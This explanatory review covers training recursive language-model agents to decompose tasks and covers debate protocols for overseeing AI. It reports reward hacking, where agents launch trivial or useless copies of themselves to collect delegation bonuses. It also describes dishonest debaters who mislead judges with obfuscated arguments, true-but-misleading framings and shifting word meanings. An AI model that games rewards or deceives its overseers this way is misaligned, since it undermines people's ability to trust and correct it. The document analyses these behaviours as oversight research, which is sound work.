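Without such training, models often divide problems badly. *Recursive Language Models* reports GPT-5.2's scores on LongCoT-mini, a collection of problems with many interdependent parts. Letting the model write code and pass parts of a problem to further model calls raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. But its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. With hints on how to decompose the problems, it scored 32% in mathematics and 46% in computer science.

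Telling a model how to decompose a task is not always enough. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, gave a model four tasks in a row, where each correct answer revealed the next task. The model completed all four 55% of the time. Telling it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47%, while training it on examples of the same strategy raised it to 78%.

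### A tree of copies

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough attempt to train this skill by trial and error, a method tested on three benchmarks. The agent works by writing short Python programs. These can call a function that launches a copy of the agent with a plain-language goal and returns the copy's answer. The parent can launch copies all at once, or one after another if a later sub-task needs an earlier answer. Copies can launch further copies up to a fixed depth, and each has a limited number of steps. A copy starts with a fresh context, so it doesn't inherit everything its parent has read.

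Each copy is a node in the tree, with the original task at the root. All copies share the same weights, so a single model has to learn when to delegate, what to ask for, how to solve the tasks it receives and how to combine the answers. In iterated amplification, *H*′ learned to divide questions by imitating *H*, but this model has no *H* to imitate.

### The reward at each node

Suppose a tree of 30 copies produces a wrong answer because one copy made a mistake. If every copy received the root's reward, training would discourage the other 29 from doing what they did, even though they did it correctly. Gandhi and colleagues therefore score each node on its own task and add a bonus for successful delegation:

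reward = *s* + λ × (average *s* of the node's direct children).

Here *s* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a node did its own task, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A node with no children gets no bonus. A program that checks the result can assign *s*, or another model can act as judge. If neither is available, each node can use the root's success instead.

The table works through some cases with λ = 0.4.

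| What the node did | Own success | Successful children | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved its task alone | 1 | – | 1.00 |
| Solved its task after a difficult division | 1 | 2 of 3 | 1.27 |
| Did the same, and launched seven trivial children as well | 1 | 9 of 10 | 1.36 |
| Solved its task alone, but launched one trivial child | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.40 |
| Failed although its children succeeded | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.40 |

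A node that does all the work itself and asks a copy to add two and two gets a higher reward than one that tries a difficult decomposition in which one of three children fails. Averaging caps the bonus at 0.4 no matter how many children a node has, but easy sub-tasks are still the surest way to reach that cap.

This inference comes from the formula, and Gandhi and colleagues address only part of it. They compared the average with a bonus for the number of successful children. With the bonus, the model launched more and more copies on easy, unnecessary sub-tasks, and its success rate dropped sharply after 40 training steps. Training with the average was stable for all 50 steps. But they did not test whether the model launches just one trivial child. That behavior could easily go unnoticed in their measurements, because one extra copy takes little compute and need not make the final answer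 wrong.

The loophole probably did little harm in their main experiments. They set λ to zero on two of the three benchmarks, because the untrained model already delegated enough. On one of those two, the judge also had instructions to fail a copy that passed on nearly its whole goal, even if its answer was correct. On the third benchmark, λ was 0.4 and the judge's instructions included no such check.

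Other developers have met the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes agents that launch useless copies of themselves to collect a bonus for working in parallel. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a language model that coordinates copies of itself, added two reward terms to shape how it delegates and gradually reduced both to zero during training.

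When λ is zero, a node gets no reward for the act of delegating, so training makes a particular way of dividing a task more likely only if the node that chose it then solves its own task.

### Comparing nodes with different tasks

Reinforcement learning requires estimating whether a reward is better or worse than expected, usually by comparing several attempts at the same task. But each tree has its own sub-tasks, so most sub-tasks are attempted only once. Gandhi and colleagues run eight independent trees for each original task and compare each node's reward with the average root reward of the other seven trees.

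Suppose λ is zero and three of the other seven trees succeed. The baseline is 3/7, or about 0.43. A node that does its task gets 1 − 0.43 = +0.57, and one that fails gets −0.43, whatever its depth. A node that does its task therefore gets credit even if its own tree fails. The baseline doesn't bias training, because it depends only on trees that the node had no part in.

The baseline also doesn't depend on how hard the sub-task was. If the original task is so hard that all seven other trees fail, the baseline is zero, and a copy that adds two and two gets the full +1. This reinforces how the copy did the sum rather than the parent's decision to delegate it, so it is more likely to add noise than to teach the model to delegate sums. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that other baselines might be less noisy, but theirs doesn't require training a separate model to predict rewards.

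Trees usually have many more nodes near the bottom than near the top. To stop the lower levels from dominating, each node at depth *d* receives the weight

*N* / ((*D* + 1) × *N*_d),

where *N* is the number of nodes in the batch, *N*_d is the number at that depth, and *D* is the greatest depth. In a batch with 10 roots, 40 children and 200 grandchildren, the weights are about 8.3, 2.1 and 0.4, so each level supplies a third of the update. Without weights, the grandchildren would supply 80% of it, and the model would learn rather little from the first division of each task.

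Both parts of the method seem to matter. In a shorter experiment on one benchmark, the trained agent solved 89% of the test tasks. It solved 75% without the weights, 79% when every copy received the root's reward, and 61% with both changes.

### Three benchmarks

In each main experiment, the comparison is with the same model trained by reinforcement learning to work alone.

| Benchmark | Model | Who or what scored sub-tasks | λ | Single agent | Recursive agent |
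|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth | Qwen3-4B | A program | 0 | 73% | 96% |
| Oolong-Real | Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| DeepDive | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 24% | 40% |

TextCraft-Synth is a crafting game in which making one item can require making several others first. Gandhi and colleagues trained both agents only on medium tasks, which are four to six levels deep. On hard tasks, with seven to nine levels, the recursive agent succeeded 88% of the time and the single agent 20%. Even with 25 tries per task, the single agent solved only 48% of the hard tasks. The recursive agent was also 2.5 times faster on the hard tasks that both solved, because it could make many ingredients at once.

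However, the game provides much of the decomposition. Each recipe lists its ingredients, the agent can look up how many levels of crafting an item needs, and the prompt recommends delegating the intermediate items. The model therefore mostly had to learn when and how much to delegate, not how to divide the task.

The questions in Oolong-Real are about transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games. The transcripts are at least 55,000 tokens long, but during training the model could take in only 32,000 tokens at once. The prompt again supplied a rule, to cut the transcript into chunks of about 32,000 characters and give each to a copy of the model. For a while the model instead printed the whole transcript into its own context and ran out of room, but it later returned to using chunks.

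A fixed procedure called chain of agents, in which workers read the chunks in order and pass a summary along, scored 0.203 on the same test. But it used the model that had learned to work alone, so the gap between 0.203 and 0.320 could come from choosing a decomposition freely, from training with one, or from both.

DeepDive leaves more of the choice to the agent. One question describes a Southeast Asian state and its last ruler, alludes to a legend about a woman on a mountain, and asks when a film of the legend came out. The agent has to work out which of these to identify first. The recursive agent answered 20 of 50 test questions correctly, and the single agent answered 12. With so few questions, chance could explain much of the difference. The recursive agent also took about 18 times as long on the questions both answered, because each search depended on the one before.

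Delegation isn't worthwhile for every task. When Gandhi and colleagues trained agents to find a single relevant email, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports that on randomly drawn coding tasks, parallel sub-agents improved the final score only slightly and cost several times as much.

### An agent that judges its own sub-tasks

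Scoring every node takes many calls to a judge, and a verdict of success or failure does not show whether the sub-task was worth creating. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model to decompose tasks, solve them and judge the results.

Before a parent launches a copy, it writes a short list of success criteria, with weights that add up to 1. It can't revise the list later. When the copy finishes, the same model scores it from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the weighted average becomes the copy's reward. A copy that doesn't complete its sub-task gets zero. Suppose the sub-task is to fetch three carrots from a shared kitchen, with a weight of 0.7 on having the carrots and 0.3 on leaving the knife for others. A copy that brings the carrots but keeps the knife gets 0.7.

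A model that marks its own work may learn to write criteria that are easy to meet. If success on the whole task were the reward for writing criteria, the model's criteria and solutions could adapt to each other, raising scores without improving the work. Lyu and colleagues train the writing of criteria on a separate signal. At a point where the agent delegates, they duplicate the environment's state and let eight copies attempt the same sub-task. A program or an external model then determines which attempts succeeded.

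Good criteria should give successes higher scores than failures. For each success with score *s*₁ and failure with score *s*₂, the penalty is

max(0, δ − *s*₁ + *s*₂),

where δ is the margin by which the success should win. With a margin of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, scores of 0.8 for the success and 0.7 for the failure give a penalty of 0.1. If the failure gets 0.8 and the success 0.7, the penalty is 0.3. The absolute scores don't matter, so the model gains nothing by writing criteria that every attempt can meet.

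Lyu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B on a version of TextCraft-Synth with an extra, harder level, and on TextWorld-Sync, where agents prepare several dishes in one kitchen. The agents may have to compete for a single knife or wait for someone to open a door. A program checked the finished dishes but couldn't check the sub-tasks the agents invented, so an external model judged those. The figures are average success rates over three training runs.

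| Method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Self-scoring, with no training in writing criteria | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Self-scoring, with that training | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus a reward for decomposition | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Self-scoring alone gained about three points on the first benchmark and lost almost one on the second. Lyu and colleagues explain that an untrained model writes criteria that don't match real success, so making the score more detailed doesn't make it more accurate. They also tried rewarding criteria that spread different attempts' scores widely apart, which requires no outside check. Adding this reward lowered success on TextCraft-Synth from 74.8% to 65.8%. Criteria that score every failure above every success can spread the scores just as widely as good criteria do.

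They also conclude that trained self-judging works better than using an external judge directly. The evidence is weak on TextCraft-Synth, because having a much stronger model write and apply the criteria gave 73.1%, and results varied by more than a point between training runs. The evidence is stronger in the kitchen, where the agent trained with its own scores reached 60.3%, while Recursive Agent Optimization, which relied on the external judge at every node, reached 51.9%. The complete method also made about a quarter as many calls to that judge, although training took nearly twice as long.

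### A reward for the decomposition itself

The last row of the table adds a reward for each decision to delegate. If the whole task succeeds, the reward is the share of the tree's leaves (copies that launch no others) that lie beneath that delegation. For example, in a successful tree with ten leaves, a delegation with six leaves beneath it gets 0.6. If the whole task fails, every delegation gets zero.

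In the kitchen, this raised success on the hardest tasks from 5.4% to 22.9% but lowered it on medium tasks from 92.6% to 85.0%. It made almost no difference on TextCraft-Synth, perhaps because the sub-tasks there depend less on one another.

Lyu and colleagues say that trivial hand-offs score close to zero under this rule, which is true if other copies do most of the work. But a parent that does nearly everything itself and delegates one trivial sub-task gets a reward of 1, because its tree has a single leaf and the delegation covers all of it. A parent that passes its entire task to one child also gets 1, while a parent that divides the task among five equal children gets 0.2 for each. These results are also inferred from the formula. Lyu and colleagues mention that the reward treats all leaves as equally important, but they don't discuss these cases. Only two of every 20 training updates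 use this reward, which may have limited its effect.

Another approach is to give no separate reward for dividing the task. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), the only reward is for a correct final answer, and judgements of each sub-agent's report determine how much of the credit or blame it receives. A misleading report can therefore get less credit when the run succeeds, and a useful one can get less blame when the run fails.

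### In what sense the learned rules are principled

Rules learned in this way are principled in that training selects them by their success. The model tries many decompositions, and those that lead to correct results become more common. Defenders of iterated amplification hoped a large tree of questions might do the same. It works here because these benchmarks provide an outside measure of success, which amplification lacks. If a model can try a decomposition thousands of times and learn the results, it need not choose blindly where an overseer would have to.

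Selecting decompositions by reward is only as reliable as the reward itself. On Oolong-Real and DeepDive, whole tasks were checked against known answers, but GPT-5-mini judged the sub-tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* warns that if the judge belongs to the same family as the model in training, the two can drift together until the reward carries no information.

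These rewards also don't favour decompositions that a person can follow. A recursive agent can earn full reward with sub-tasks that would baffle an overseer, as long as its copies understand them. Assistive value, by contrast, depended on people's success in repairing a program, so a decomposition that confused them scored badly.

Rewarding success also doesn't determine a unique rule. Zhang and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning on the same collection of tasks. The weaker one came to rely more on ordinary code, and the share of its runs with any delegation fell from 50% to 36%. The stronger one delegated in about as many runs as before but made more than twice as many calls to copies of itself. Training reinforced each model's existing habits, so the rule a developer ends up with depends partly on the starting model.

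### Transfer to other tasks

Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate agent for each benchmark and left transfer between domains to future work. They also note that their sub-tasks were mostly smaller versions of the parent task, whereas real projects often need sub-tasks of quite different kinds.

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between domains using the set-up from *Recursive Language Models*, training only the model's top-level decisions. In one experiment, they trained it to find documents with similar writing styles, then tested it on finding similar mathematics problems. In another, they trained it on opinions in Twitter posts, then tested it on finding errors in transcripts from language models. Its scores in the new domain rose along with its training scores, and it transferred better than the alternatives they tried. The strategy could stay the same because copies of the model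 handled whatever was specific to the subject.

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect this. They argue that a model that sees the full record of its work can fit the training tasks by relying on details outside the current sub-task, learning shortcuts that fail when those details change. A copy that sees only its own sub-task can't learn these shortcuts.

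Transfer was weaker when the new tasks did not clearly share a structure with the old ones. On eight harder tests, the same kind of training raised the stronger model's average score from 46.1 to 48.5. About 70% of that gain came from one test closely related to two of the training tasks, and three scores fell slightly. A different method raised the average to 58.5. Claude Opus 5.5 studied examples of each kind of test, proposed a way to decompose it, and built practice tasks that the same decomposition would solve. The trained model then learned from worked solutions. This method is closer to learning from written examples than to discovering a rule through reward.

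All of this evidence comes from tasks that someone could score. *RubricEM* (2026) goes somewhat further. It trains a research agent "beyond verifiable rewards" and has the agent write a plan and strict grading criteria before it starts. But written criteria can contain the same value judgements as a list of sub-questions. Lyu and colleagues leave to future work tasks whose final outcome nobody can check exactly.

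A city could train a recursive agent on finished transit projects whose final costs and passenger numbers it knows. The agent might well learn good ways to divide questions about cost and ridership, and these could carry over to the two new designs. But training on those records wouldn't favor any particular way of weighing a cheaper line against a district's access to the hospital.

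## Letting opposing debaters choose the sub-questions

A recursive agent can learn good decompositions from reward only if someone can score the results. Debate is meant for questions where nobody can do this. Two AI systems with opposing interests choose which sub-questions to discuss, and the judge only has to settle a small point at the end.

### The rules of debate

In Irving and colleagues' initial version, the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss. The debaters may give the same answer. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question.

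Later versions make the decomposition explicit. One debater, the *proposer*, supports an answer with several sub-claims. The other, the *challenger*, contests one of them. The proposer supports that sub-claim with further sub-claims, the challenger contests one of those, and so on until a sub-claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The judge's ruling on it decides the whole debate.

With five sub-claims per step and six steps, the full tree has 5⁶ = 15,625 sub-claims at the bottom. The debaters state only 30 sub-claims, and the judge rules on one. If the answer is wrong and the challenger can always tell which sub-claim is false, six choices lead to an error that the judge can see. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such a shortcut is necessary because an AI system's own computation may be short, while a version that people can check may be far too long to write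 out.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to a very large number. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. The challenger picks a half with a wrong count, the proposer divides it again, and they continue until a single number is left. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 rounds. The judge then only has to do some arithmetic and check whether one number is prime.

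### What an opponent can find

In an online discussion of the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano wrote that he thought debate's main advantage was in choosing which sub-questions to train on. Iterated amplification might never visit an error deep in its tree. If one leaf of the 15,625-leaf tree contained an error, training on 10,000 random paths would miss it slightly more than half the time. A debater that knew about the error would choose the sub-questions that lead to it, because exposing it wins the debate.

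Irving made the related point in the same discussion that a person may find it hard to ask the sub-question that would reveal a flaw. In the dying bees example, a debater that had come across the supplier's name could raise it even if the overseer would never have thought to ask. This partly answers the critics who say that choosing sub-questions well requires understanding the problem, since the debaters may understand it even if the overseer doesn't.

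Christiano thought it mattered little whether the judge or the debaters formally direct the process, because an overseer in amplification can always ask the assistant which sub-question to ask next. The difference is in the incentives, since the assistant in amplification is trained to answer each sub-question as if it were the original one, while each statement in a debate has to help one side win.

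This incentive can also mislead the judge. Another participant pointed out that even an honest, well-calibrated proposer will be too confident about some of its sub-claims, and the challenger can look for the worst of them. Suppose an answer rests on 20 pieces of evidence, each 90% likely to be sound. About two will be unsound, and a challenger that finds one of them could win even if the other 18 are enough to support the answer. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

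### True sub-claims in a misleading frame

OpenAI tested debate in late 2019 with people in all the roles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, while the other defended a wrong one by any means. The goal was for non-expert judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

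In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak points. The team therefore required each argument to contain two to four short claims and focused the next round on one contested claim.

However, dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Letting the challenger contest any sub-claim does little to stop such an argument. For example, a proposer might argue that the second transit design is better because it is cheaper, is faster and carries more people. If all three claims are true, the challenger has nothing to contest, so the debate never covers the district that loses its link to the hospital.

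The team responded by having both debaters present their own argument and by allowing objections to an argument's overall structure. In a later version of the rules, each round also included the question of which answer looked better given everything said in it. The challenger could then contest whether three true claims about cost, speed and capacity were enough to settle the matter.

Decomposition also separates claims from their context, which makes it easier to shift the meaning of a word. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower as the air escapes, so its displacement increases and water spills over. The argument works only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone in one claim and the ice with its air in another. Barnes and colleagues proposed letting a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent that had not seen the later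 rounds. If the copy's answer is consistent, the challenger knows which claim to attack, and if not, the challenger can show the judge the contradiction.

They also had to decide who picks the next sub-claim when the debaters disagree. If the choice alternates at random, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reaches a point the judge can settle. They eventually decided to deduct a small part of a debater's score for each choice. If only one debater is willing to accept the deduction, that debater chooses. If both are willing, the choice goes to one of them at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

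### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a problem that none of these rules solved. A dishonest debater can often construct an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of smaller primes no one has found. A quick test proves that these smaller factors exist without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that there are none, and divides this into two sub-claims: there is no prime factor below some number *X*, and there is none above it. At least one of these must be false. But a challenger that could always tell which one to contest could use that ability to find the factors, which is beyond any known method.

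Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works for any false statement *F*. The proposer picks another statement, *A*, that is about as likely to be true as false as far as either debater knows. It then makes two sub-claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these imply *F*. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the sub-claims is false, but finding out which requires knowing whether *A* is true. Suppose that the challenger contests one of them, *C*. The proposer picks a new uncertain statement, *B*, and makes two more sub-claims:

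- *B* implies *C*.
- If *B* implies *C*, then *C* is true.

If *C* is true, both of these are true. If *C* is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on *B*. The number of sub-claims at the bottom of the tree therefore doubles with each round, but at most one of them is false. A challenger that has to guess has a one in 64 chance of finding it after six rounds, and about one in a million after 20.

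The challenger's choice is useful only if the challenger knows which sub-claim is false. The proposer can make this impossible by choosing sub-claims that sound relevant but that neither side can settle, and it can do so without knowing where the error is.

Taking away this freedom would not fully solve the problem. Suppose that both debaters know the exact count of some objects in a large range but can only estimate the counts for smaller ranges, and that the rule always divides the range in half. A proposer that overstates the total by eight can spread the excess, so that each half is about four too high, each quarter about two and each eighth about one. The challenger cannot tell an excess of four from an error in its own estimate, so it picks a half at random. By the time the range is small enough to count, the proposer's figure is probably correct. Barnes and colleagues described this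 case in their earlier report.

Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones to a judge. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial trees of honest arguments for the physics questions. Each tree was less than half filled in but already had about 30 sub-claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a sub-claim to favour the honest side. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, almost every step that the judge checks will be correct, and the debaters will disagree about how likely a hidden error is.

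One reader suggested a further debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that a debater might be unable to convey their reasons. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean. They may well recognise a bad decomposition, but have no step-by-step argument that a judge could check.

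It is unclear how common obfuscated arguments would be outside these experiments. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct one for every physics question they had studied, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

Iterated amplification has an equivalent problem. Barnes explained that a decomposition there can contain sub-questions that the assistant does not know how to answer. Such a decomposition can give a wrong answer, and it isn't always possible to tell it from a good one without working through the whole tree.

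Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if a random search would expose its errors. Such a search works for small arguments and for robust ones, which fail only if they contain many errors. Later protocols are designed to make debaters use robust arguments.

### Making the proposer find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give both choices to the same debater. The *prover* writes the sub-claims and also picks which one to pursue. The *estimator* only says how likely they are to be true. A debate proceeds as follows:

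1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover offers sub-claims, and the estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false among them.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debaters repeat the process with that sub-claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

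The prover earns points for errors in the estimator's probabilities, but only if it correctly says whether they are too high or too low. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover can recover early losses once the judge's ruling shows that the estimator was wrong.

Suppose the prover offers five sub-claims, all of them necessary for the conclusion, and exactly one is false but neither side knows which. The estimator can give each sub-claim an 80% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. To win points, the prover would have to identify a sub-claim for which 80% is clearly wrong, and it can't. The prover therefore loses, whereas in ordinary debate the challenger would lose because it couldn't find the false sub-claim.

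But the same reply can be used against an honest argument. If all five sub-claims are true, a dishonest estimator can give each of them a probability of 80%. The honest prover objects that this is too low and offers five more sub-claims in support of one of them. The estimator gives each of these 96%, and its error keeps shrinking fivefold each round. After six rounds its probability is wrong by only one part in 15,625, which earns the prover almost nothing.

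The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend on such small differences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-*stable* if, for every ε, the combined answer has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. If a conclusion needs all five of its sub-claims, ρ is 5, so a 1% chance of error in each can produce a 5% chance of error in the conclusion. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the five and all five are true, at least three sub-answers have to be wrong at once to change the conclusion, so ρ is 5/3.

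An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every sub-question and its decomposition is stable at every point the debate might reach. One such decomposition is enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to make the prover choose it, because the prover loses on average with unstable ones. They offer no method for finding it, so the search works by trial and error, much as it does for recursive agents.

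If no stable decomposition exists, or the prover can't find one, the protocol rejects the argument even if it is correct. The estimator can still defeat false arguments, so the protocol sacrifices usefulness for safety. Developers should also be able to use the prover's average score to check whether training has succeeded. With *d* levels, a prover that reliably answers correctly with stable arguments scores at least about 1/ρ^(*d*+1). For ρ = 2 and six levels, this is 1/128 on a scale from −1 to 1, so measuring it might take a great many debates.

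The prover can also use only a limited number of sub-claims at each step. The bound on the estimator's computation includes the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims, so each additional sub-claim multiplies that factor by eight. This limit is awkward because the most stable arguments often draw on dozens of separate pieces of evidence.

The first version of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem that a July 2026 revision fixed. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol, Barnes replied that the technical work had impressed her, but she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition.

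### Leaving the choice to a weighted lottery

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, three of the four people who wrote Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) had found and corrected that error. Their protocol is simpler, handles the same class of problems, and no longer requires the challenger to know which sub-claim is false.

It uses two components. The *one-step aggregator* is a rule for combining answers, such as "the claim is true if most of the sub-claims are true". Everyone agrees on it before the debate begins. It must give the right answer whenever the sub-answers are right, and it can reject decompositions that are too hard to verify. The *decomposition tree* contains the sub-questions, and the proposer writes it as the debate goes on. Each round has three steps:

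1. The proposer divides the current question and answers every sub-question. The aggregator must turn these answers into the one that the proposer has already given, or the proposer loses.
2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the sub-answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, ρ, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a sub-question by lottery, with a greater chance for those that matter more to the result, and the next round is about that one.

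At the bottom of the tree, the judge checks the proposer's answer. *Fractional block sensitivity* is equivalent to stability as Brown-Cohen and colleagues now define it.

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most published papers support it. Suppose the proposer says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers cited as support do not support it, so a random pick from the cited papers exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time, and ρ is 4. If the proposer instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn the result. The challenger would have to check all 50, and ρ is 50.

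With *d* levels, one run of the debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, so catching it reliably takes on the order of ρ^*d* runs. Checking the whole tree would take *q*^*d* judgements. The table applies this to trees with five sub-claims per step and six levels, assuming the proposer makes the same kind of claim at every step.

| What the conclusion needs | Sub-claims said to be true | ρ | ρ⁶ |
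|---|---|---|---|
| All five sub-claims | 5 | 5 | 15,625 |
| A majority | 3 | 3 | 729 |
| A majority | 4 | 2 | 64 |
| A majority | 5 | 5/3 | about 21 |

All four trees have 15,625 leaves, but the number of runs differs by a factor of more than 700. If every sub-claim is necessary, the protocol saves nothing compared with checking the whole tree.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on a given tree. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step and each leaf is a different question, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^*d* human judgements. That is about 51 for the third row and 12,500 for the first. The proof assumes that requesting verdicts is a protocol's only way to get information about human judgement. Li and colleagues suggest that progress might come from relaxing this assumption, or from using the challenger's ability to solve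 the same problems as the proposer.

The protocol gives up the advantage that Christiano saw in debate in 2018, because no debater steers towards a hidden error. Random selection works only because a false conclusion has to rest on enough false sub-claims for a random choice to find one. In return, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that the estimator can win on average, with a strategy that may depend on the prover's.

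Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Li and colleagues assume that a good decomposition exists. This means a tree whose sensitivity stays within the limit at every step and whose sub-questions the proposer can write and answer in a reasonable time. Their theorem counts the time this takes but gives no method for doing it.

The aggregator is also a choice. For the transit question, the city could agree before the debate that the better design is the one that better serves most of five groups of residents. If the second design is better for four of the five, ρ is only 2, and a debate could check that with little work. But the fifth group is the people who lose their link to the hospital, and this rule lets the other four outvote them. Requiring that no group be worse off would protect them, but the conclusion would then need all five sub-claims, which is the case in the table that takes the most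 work to check.

### Whether real questions have stable decompositions

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has examined what a developer would need to show before relying on debate to train an AI system for research. It treats debate as a shortcut for an impractically large process that would explore every argument and counterargument. The developer would have to show that small errors in the shortcut don't change the outcome, which is again a stability requirement. UK AISI was not yet sure how to support this claim and left the space for evidence blank.

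It also notes that stability may not hold for the questions people care about, and suggests looking for ways to make unstable computations stable. This would be a method for finding better decompositions, but UK AISI lists it as future work. Another open problem is that prover-estimator debate doesn't penalise a prover for using a term in different senses in different sub-claims, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg". Questioning earlier copies of a debater addresses this, but no one has yet combined the two methods.

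Experiments have provided little evidence on these questions so far. According to UK AISI, most of them used a single collection of questions, QuALITY, and simple protocols with few levels of recursion. Debaters in such experiments have few decompositions to choose between and little opportunity to hide an error. UK AISI therefore considers it unknown whether obfuscated arguments emerge in training as theory predicts, and whether instability is a real obstacle.

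## Whether an overseer can check a learned rule for decomposing

An assistant may learn a better rule for decomposing questions than the overseer could have written, but the overseer still has to decide whether to rely on it. Suppose the assistant proposes to start the transit question with the households along the construction route. Whether that is a good place to start may itself be a hard question. The overseer could ask the assistant to decompose that question too, but then someone has to judge the second decomposition, which may require a third, and so on.

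### Asking which sub-question to ask

Christiano remarks in passing that an overseer can always ask the assistant which sub-question to ask next. This suggests a solution, because it treats the choice as one more question. In the same online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, he describes a form of training that would cover this question too. The assistant gives two answers to a question, and the overseer decides which is better, asking the assistant further sub-questions along the way. The assistant learns to give the answers that overseers prefer. Overseers judge the answers to the sub-questions in the same way.

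Here the two answers would be two candidate sub-questions. For the city, one might be "what will each design cost to build?" and the other "which districts would lose a service they have now?" To compare them, the overseer could ask:

- How accurately can the assistant answer each one?
- Could the answer change which design looks better?
- Does anything else matter more than either of them?

The first of these is easier than the transit question, because the overseer can test the assistant on finished projects. The second may also be easier, because a rough range of possible answers is enough. The third is not clearly easier, because knowing what matters most requires knowing a good deal about both designs. Critics of factored cognition raised this difficulty.

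The regress therefore ends only if the overseer can judge some questions about decompositions unaided and every harder question of this kind breaks into easier ones. Christiano's answer removes the need for a separate method of choosing sub-questions, but it still relies on the overseer's starting competence.

That competence need not be great. Suppose a share *q* of the assistant's candidates are useful. When exactly one of two candidates is useful, the overseer picks it with probability *c*. The share of useful candidates among the winners is then

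*q*² + 2*cq*(1 − *q*).

If the assistant learns to reproduce the winners and the process repeats, a small advantage accumulates. Starting from *q* = 50%, an overseer who is right 60% of the time raises *q* to 74% in five rounds, and one who is right 40% of the time lowers it to 26%. If the overseer is right exactly 50% of the time, the formula reduces to *q* and the assistant learns nothing. The programmers who compared decompositions before trying them were right almost exactly 50% of the time.

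Overseers can also average 50% while making consistent mistakes. Those who like short plans will choose well only when the short plan is better. Training on their choices would teach the assistant to write short plans even for questions where a longer plan is better.

### What each training signal can teach

A rule for decomposing can learn from the overseer's example, from the overseer's preferences, or from measured results.

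| Training signal | What the assistant learns | What the signal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the overseer | The overseer's habits, good and bad | Examples of the overseer's decompositions |
| The overseer's preference between decompositions | To propose what looks helpful | An overseer who chooses better than chance |
| Measured results | To propose what works by that measure | An outside measure |

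Imitation is the only one of the three that doesn't require anyone to say which decomposition is better. OpenAI describes iterated amplification as building up a training signal from scratch. An imitated rule is also fairly easy to check, because the overseer can compare its sub-questions with the ones they would have asked.

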